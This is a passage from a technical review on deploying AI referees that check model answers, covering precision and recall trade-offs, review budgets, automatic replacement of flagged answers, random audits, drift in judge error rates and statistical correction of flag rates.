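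This check is a vote between two translators, and they can make the same mistakes. Both began from the same partly trained model, and 19 of the 132 formulas they agreed on were wrong for some possible figures or dates. In 16 of those 19, the only mistake was applying a limit on or before the day it took effect. Translators from different model families agreed on fewer covenants, 78% to 79%, but the formulas they agreed on answered 99.9% to 100% of questions correctly. A lender could accept less automation to get fewer shared mistakes.

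The real error rates may be higher. Hall and Eiers made up the companies' figures and kept only covenants that two language models interpreted identically, which favors simple wording. They also used one of those models to train the translators, so the reference answers may contain some of the same mistakes as the translations. On the 27 covenants with changing dates or special conditions, the formulas gave correct answers to 88.8% of questions, compared with 96.3% on the rest.

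### Numerical checks on formal mathematics

Mathematicians can write theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Lean can't check whether the Lean version of a theorem means the same as the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a referee for this problem that combines language models with two mechanical checks. A numerical check evaluates the statement at sample points, for example to see whether both sides of an equation are equal. A vacuity check looks for statements that are trivially true, for example because their assumptions contradict each other.

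The referee rejects a statement if any check objects. The table compares it with GPT-5.5 alone on three collections, using the collections' own labels.

| Collection | Recall, GPT-5.5 | Recall, combined | FPR, GPT-5.5 | FPR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 90.3% | 98.3% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation | 90.6% | 97.2% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 87.3% | 93.1% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

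The combined referee accepted the fewest wrong statements of any method tested, but it also flagged many more statements labelled correct than GPT-5.5 did. If 5% of statements were wrong, its precision on Beyond Compilation would be about 12%, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

However, many of those apparent false alarms pointed to real defects. On Beyond Compilation, experts reviewed the flagged statements that the collection labelled correct and judged only 35 of the flags to be false alarms. Correcting the labels would reduce the combined FPR to about 19%. We can't correct GPT-5.5's rate the same way because the published review doesn't cover its verdicts separately.

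The numerical check was much more precise than the combination, which required a statement to pass every check. In Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 76 statements. Of these, 35 were labelled "incorrect" and 41 were labelled "correct", but the experts found a real defect in all 41. The combination was less precise because it included false alarms from the other checks, 25 from the language-model checks and 10 from the vacuity check.

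Most of the defects behind those 41 flags were in the original mathematics, not the translation. According to one theorem, a single constant C bounds the error of a series approximation everywhere in a disk. For eᶻ, the numerical check found a case where this bound becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². That requires C ≥ 1/|z|, which no fixed C can satisfy as z approaches zero. The language-model judges accepted the Lean version because it was a faithful translation of a false statement. A team that only wants to detect translation errors might count this flag as a false alarm.

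The numerical check flagged only a third of the statements labelled incorrect in Beyond Compilation, and it can't evaluate many definitions, limits or infinite sums. It can also miss an error that affects only a few points, or a translation that covers too narrow a range of numbers. On a collection of research-level mathematics, it flagged 12 statements, but four were false alarms because the checker had matched the project's definitions to the wrong calculations.

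## How should a referee be run once it is deployed?

When a deployed referee flags an answer, a person can review it, the answering model can try again, or the system can withhold or replace it. Each action helps if the answer is wrong but has a downside if it is correct, so whether to act depends on the referee's precision.

Let B be the benefit of acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of acting on a correct one, and P the precision. Acting on a flag gains P·B − (1 − P)·c on average, which is positive when:

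P > c / (B + c)

Suppose withholding a wrong answer does four times as much good as withholding a correct one does harm. Withholding flagged answers is then worthwhile if more than 20% of them are wrong. A referee with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate meets that condition when 5% of all answers are wrong, since its precision is 32%, but not when 2% are wrong, since its precision is then 16%.

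Human review takes time whether or not the flag is right. If a review takes time r and correcting a wrong answer saves time V, then B = V − r and c = r, and the condition becomes P > r/V. For example, if a review takes five minutes and correcting a wrong answer saves an hour of work, review saves time overall when precision is above about 8%.

In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) calculated similar break-even costs for scientific screening. One task was to decide whether a material's band gap, an electronic property, exceeds a threshold when only a prediction of another property is available. Deciding from the prediction alone gave the wrong result for 20.3% of materials. Deciding only 2.46% of cases immediately and measuring the band gap in the rest cut the error rate to 0.128%. Dividing the errors avoided by the number of measurements gives the break-even cost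 of a measurement, 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision.

In a toxicology task, the simple policy was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, so a measurement was worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. The same calculation applies to referees, although these data don't involve them. If reviewers correct every wrong answer they see, the number of errors avoided per review equals the precision, which gives the same condition as before. If the two kinds of wrong decision have different costs, Mansouri and Arai's formula weights the avoided errors of each kind separately.

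Some harms of flagging are hard to quantify. A flag on a citation amounts to accusing a named author, and Kim and colleagues advise against rejecting papers automatically. They recommend that a person make the decision, that each flag list the databases searched and what they returned, and that authors be able to clear a flag by supplying a working identifier or database record.

### Replacing flagged answers automatically

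Suppose a system replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt. The referee has 80% recall and a 10% FPR. The new attempt repairs 60% of the wrong answers the referee caught and spoils 15% of the correct answers it wrongly flagged. For 1,000 answers, the result depends on how many were wrong at the start:

| | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 16 |
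| Wrong answers repaired | 48 | 9.6 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Net change in correct answers | +34.5 | −5.1 |

Comparing the average gain and loss from replacing answers leads to the same conclusion. Replacing a wrong answer gains 0.6 correct answers on average and replacing a correct one loses 0.15, so replacing flagged answers increases the number of correct answers when the referee's precision is above 20%. Its precision is 47% in the first case, where replacement helps, and 14% in the second, where it hurts. The break-even point is reached when about 3% of all answers are wrong.

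*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of caught errors that the new attempt repairs and s is the share of wrongly flagged answers that it spoils, then:

error rate afterwards = b(1 − R·p) + (1 − b)·F·s

The repair rate depends on what the model receives for its second attempt. If the model never learned a rare chemical's identity, asking it again without the reference value will rarely produce the right answer, however good the referee is.

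Studies of self-correction often report the combined rates, R·p and F·s. In *AMTFV* (2026), a method for checking mathematical answers repaired 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of correct ones. *BiVerify* (2026) reports 261 repaired answers and 22 spoiled ones, with accuracy rising from 45.6% to 65.7%. Those figures imply a total of about 1,190 answers, about 650 of them initially wrong. The last column below shows the base rate at which repairs and spoiled answers would cancel out. ProgCo and ProgCo-Py are comparison methods from the AMTFV experiments.

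| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BiVerify* | about 40% | about 4% | 9% |
| *AMTFV* | 18.4% | 2.8% | 13% |
| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% | 26% |
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | 28% |

If these rates stayed the same for a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, all four methods would make it less accurate. But the rates could well change, because a stronger model might spoil fewer correct answers and its remaining errors might be harder to repair. A team therefore has to measure both rates on its own model, as *Correction and Corruption* (2026) does for each revision step it studies.

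Repeated checking can also undo repairs. In the BiVerify experiments, 288 wrong answers became correct at some point, but 27 of them ended up wrong again. The first two checks produced 84.6% of the total improvement.

Replacing flagged answers does not fix the errors that the referee misses. In the example with 100 wrong answers, 20 are not flagged, so they would remain even if every replacement were correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models what happens when developers also retrain the answering model. Training on corrected errors may remove some of the missed ones too, if the answering model generalises. But training on every answer the referee accepts includes the missed errors as correct examples. The paper's analysis assumes that the referee's blind spots never change, so it is better evidence of how retraining affects errors than of how large the effects are.

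### Thresholds and review budgets

Reviewers can usually read only a limited number of flags. Suppose a referee checks 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them wrong, and the team can choose among three operating points with about the same discrimination. If there are more flags than reviewers can read, the team picks at random which ones to review.

| Recall | FPR | Flags | Precision | Errors found, 100 reviews | Errors found, 300 reviews |
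|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | 66 | 57% | 38 | 38 |
| 90% | 10% | 140 | 32% | 32 | 45 |
| 97% | 25% | 286 | 17% | 17 | 49 |

With 100 reviews, the operating point with the lowest recall finds the most errors, because false alarms take up fewer of the reviews. The best threshold flags just enough answers to use every review. For 100 reviews, that would be a recall of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 6%, which finds about 42 errors.

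A larger budget isn't always worth using. Moving from the second operating point to the third adds 146 flags, but only 3.5 of them (2.4%) are right. If review is worthwhile above a precision of 5%, the third operating point looks worthwhile at 17% overall, but the flags it adds are not worth reviewing. The team should apply the cost rule to the flags that a looser threshold adds.

The same comparison can help in choosing between models. Among the citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had much higher recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also a higher FPR. At a 2% base rate, for every 1,000 references checked, Opus would catch 8.6 more false references and raise about 102 more false alarms. Opus is the better choice if missing a false reference is at least 12 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

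Kim and colleagues suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option when misses are very harmful. Its recall was only half a point higher than Opus's, but its FPR was 55 points higher. That works out to more than 5,000 extra false alarms for each extra wrong answer caught, so Opus seems preferable even then.

### Stated confidence as a threshold

To fill a review budget exactly, a team needs a score whose threshold it can adjust in small steps. A language model's stated confidence may not provide one. Kim and colleagues applied different thresholds to the stored confidence of eight models. For seven of them, the best threshold raised F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default threshold of 0.5. The models used only a few confidence values, so most threshold changes altered few verdicts. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8.2 points, but its false positive rate rose from 10.0% to 34.3%.

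F1 is a poor guide here because more than half the test entries were false, and a stricter threshold might be more useful when false entries are rare. Another analysis in the paper, more relevant to deployment, dropped each model's least confident verdicts and calculated the false positive rate on the remaining 90% of entries.

| Model | FPR, all verdicts | FPR, most confident 90% |
|---|---|---|
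| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 69.9% |

Confidence was useful for the two Claude models and nearly useless for the others, so a team has to test it on its own referee. The team also needs a plan for the entries it drops, which somebody must either check or accept unchecked.

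The number of models that flag an entry can be used as a score instead. Kim and colleagues tested this with 12 models. Requiring at least one flag gave 99.5% recall and an 88.1% FPR, requiring seven gave 77.9% and 19.1%, and requiring 11 gave 49.5% and 4.7%. A team using this method can adjust the threshold one vote at a time, but it has to pay for 12 calls per entry. Claude Opus 4.7 alone had higher recall and a lower FPR than the seven-vote rule.

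### Checking unflagged answers

Suppose a referee flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers find that 45 are wrong and 55 are correct. The team now knows that precision is 45%, but it doesn't know recall, because nobody has counted the wrong answers among the 900 unflagged answers. If there are 5, recall is 90%, and if there are 180, it is 20%. The FPR is also unknown, since it depends on how many of the 900 are correct, but it varies much less, from 5.8% to 7.1% in these two cases.

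A referee that flags nothing gives even less information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge in a production system that handles transactions through conversation. The judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

Random checks of unflagged answers solve this problem. If reviewers read 150 of the 900 and find 3 wrong, they can estimate 18 misses in total, which puts recall at 45 out of 63, or 71%. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, so recall could be from about 47% to 88%. Measuring recall precisely takes many checks when misses are rare, but even this small sample rules out a recall of 20%.

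The checks have to be random. A team that reads only the answers with the lowest stated confidence will learn little about confident errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide answers into confidence bands, sample at random within each band, and weight the results by each band's size. The estimate is unbiased even if the stated confidence is badly wrong.

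They simulated this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model was right 80.54% of the time. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 points when each band got labels in proportion to its size. It was 4.56 points when every band got the same number, because most answers fell into a few bands. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so using bands helped slightly with proportional allocation and made the estimate worse with equal allocation.

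A team can also insert answers that people have already confirmed as correct into the referee's queue. These answers form a continuous clean control arm, which measures the FPR without new human labels. They should resemble ordinary answers in topic, length and date. Reusing past false alarms would overstate the FPR because the referee has already flagged them, and reusing correct answers from the random checks would understate it because the referee has already passed them. A random sample drawn before the referee has judged any answers avoids both problems.

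### Repeating the clean arm

A referee's error rates can change even if the team changes nothing. Kim and colleagues ran their citation test on May 5 and again on September 2, 2026, with the same model names, prompt, entries and settings.

| Model | Recall, May | Recall, September | FPR, May | FPR, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 91.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |

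At a 2% base rate, Opus would have flagged about 86 of every 1,000 references in May and 169 in September. The review queue would have nearly doubled, and precision would have fallen from 17.6% to 10.7%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from 2.14 to 2.34, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.39 to −0.15, so most of the change was a greater readiness to flag.

The test had 513 valid entries, so chance is unlikely to explain the change in Opus's false positive rate, and a separate later run gave a similar rate of 16.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the service behind the model name. They reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and had not repeated the runs on Anthropic's own service, so the cause could lie with either company.

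Results from a clean arm run in May would have been misleading by September. Teams should repeat the clean arm on a schedule and whenever they change the prompt or model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%, a team needs about 230 independent clean items in each run. Using the same items each time makes the comparison more sensitive, as long as they haven't leaked into the model's training data.

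If the referee looks things up, the team should also log failed lookups. When Kim and colleagues tested their own program, using access keys and a slower request rate cut the share of entries with at least one unfinished lookup from 53.7% to 10.0%. In a smaller test on 119 entries, a model cleared 24% of the flags when the arXiv database was responding and 12% when it wasn't.

### Estimating the true error rate from the flag rate

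Teams often want to know how many of a model's answers are wrong, and the referee's flag rate is a tempting estimate. As in the earlier comparison of two models' error rates, the flag rate is y = R·b + F·(1 − b), which equals F + (R − F)·b. Subtracting F and dividing by R − F gives the error rate:

b = (y − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. If a referee with 90% recall and a 10% FPR flags 14% of answers, the estimated error rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The uncorrected flag rate is nearly three times as high.

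The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. Suppose a team measured Claude Opus 4.7's rates in May and applied them to its flags in September. If 2% of references were false, Opus would flag 16.9%, and the corrected error rate would be 14.3%.

The denominator is Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. A one-point error in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.25 points if J is 0.8, but by 25 points if J is 0.04. That is the highest J consistent with Cai and colleagues' results for the language-model verifier they tested on MATH-500.

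The formula can also give impossible results. If the flag rate is below the measured FPR, the estimated error rate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of a judge's two error rates on a set of films was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected values were negative. More labels would help in that case, but they don't always fix the problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to judges that compare pairs of answers, and 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. For 28 of these, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so the error rates in the formula probably didn't fit the conditions it was applied to.

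PPI++ is an alternative that avoids the division. It starts with the error rate in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the referee's flag rates on the full set and on the sample. If the referee is uninformative, the multiple can be close to zero, so the estimate stays near the error rate from the labelled sample.

### Allowing for uncertainty in recall and FPR

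Recall and FPR are also estimates, so a confidence interval for the corrected error rate would be too narrow if it accounted only for the number of flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers made similar comments. Its classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and wrongly matched 3 of 94 other pairs. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for recall and FPR.

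Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built the uncertainty into a test of whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit, a. They first convert the limit into a flag rate:

t = F + (R − F)·a

If R and F were known exactly and the referee had checked unlimited answers, any flag rate below t would show that the model meets the limit. Because they are estimates, Feng and colleagues require a lower flag rate. For a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, it has to be below:

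t − 1.645 × √[ t(1 − t)/n + a²R(1 − R)/n₁ + (1 − a)²F(1 − F)/n₀ ]

Here n is the number of answers the referee has checked. People labelled n₁ wrong answers to measure its recall and n₀ correct answers to measure its FPR. The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the flag rate, recall and FPR.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the referee has checked 10,000 answers with a measured recall of 90% and a measured FPR of 10%. The last column of the table below shows the true error rate that would produce the required flag rate.

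| Wrong answers labelled | Correct answers labelled | Flag rate must be below | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Both rates known exactly | | 17.4% | 9.2% |

With only 100 correct and 100 wrong answers labelled, a model with a true error rate of 6% would probably fail the test even though it is well below the limit. Most answers are correct, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Labelling 900 more correct answers would therefore remove most of the problem, whereas 900 more wrong ones would make almost no difference. For a team using this referee to estimate an error rate of 5%, the allocation formula in Choi and colleagues recommends labelling 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

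The 5% risk is approximate because the test relies on normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate with very few labels or very rare errors. They also assume that the labelled answers represent the ones the referee checks, and they advise against choosing the referee using the same labels that measure its error rates.

People could instead label a random sample and calculate the error rate without a referee. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which the referee gives a more powerful test from the same number of human labels. In the example above, if the model's true error rate is 5% and recall is 90%, the referee's FPR would have to be below about 2.2% to meet this condition, but it is 10%.

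Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for estimating accuracy, using eight models that judged each other's answers. Even with unlimited free judgements, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's answers, but accepting every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Using Sonnet 5 as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, would have required about 31% fewer labels than a random sample. With the cost of the judge's calls included, that pairing saved money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the weakest of the six pairings, a label had to cost more than $21.55.
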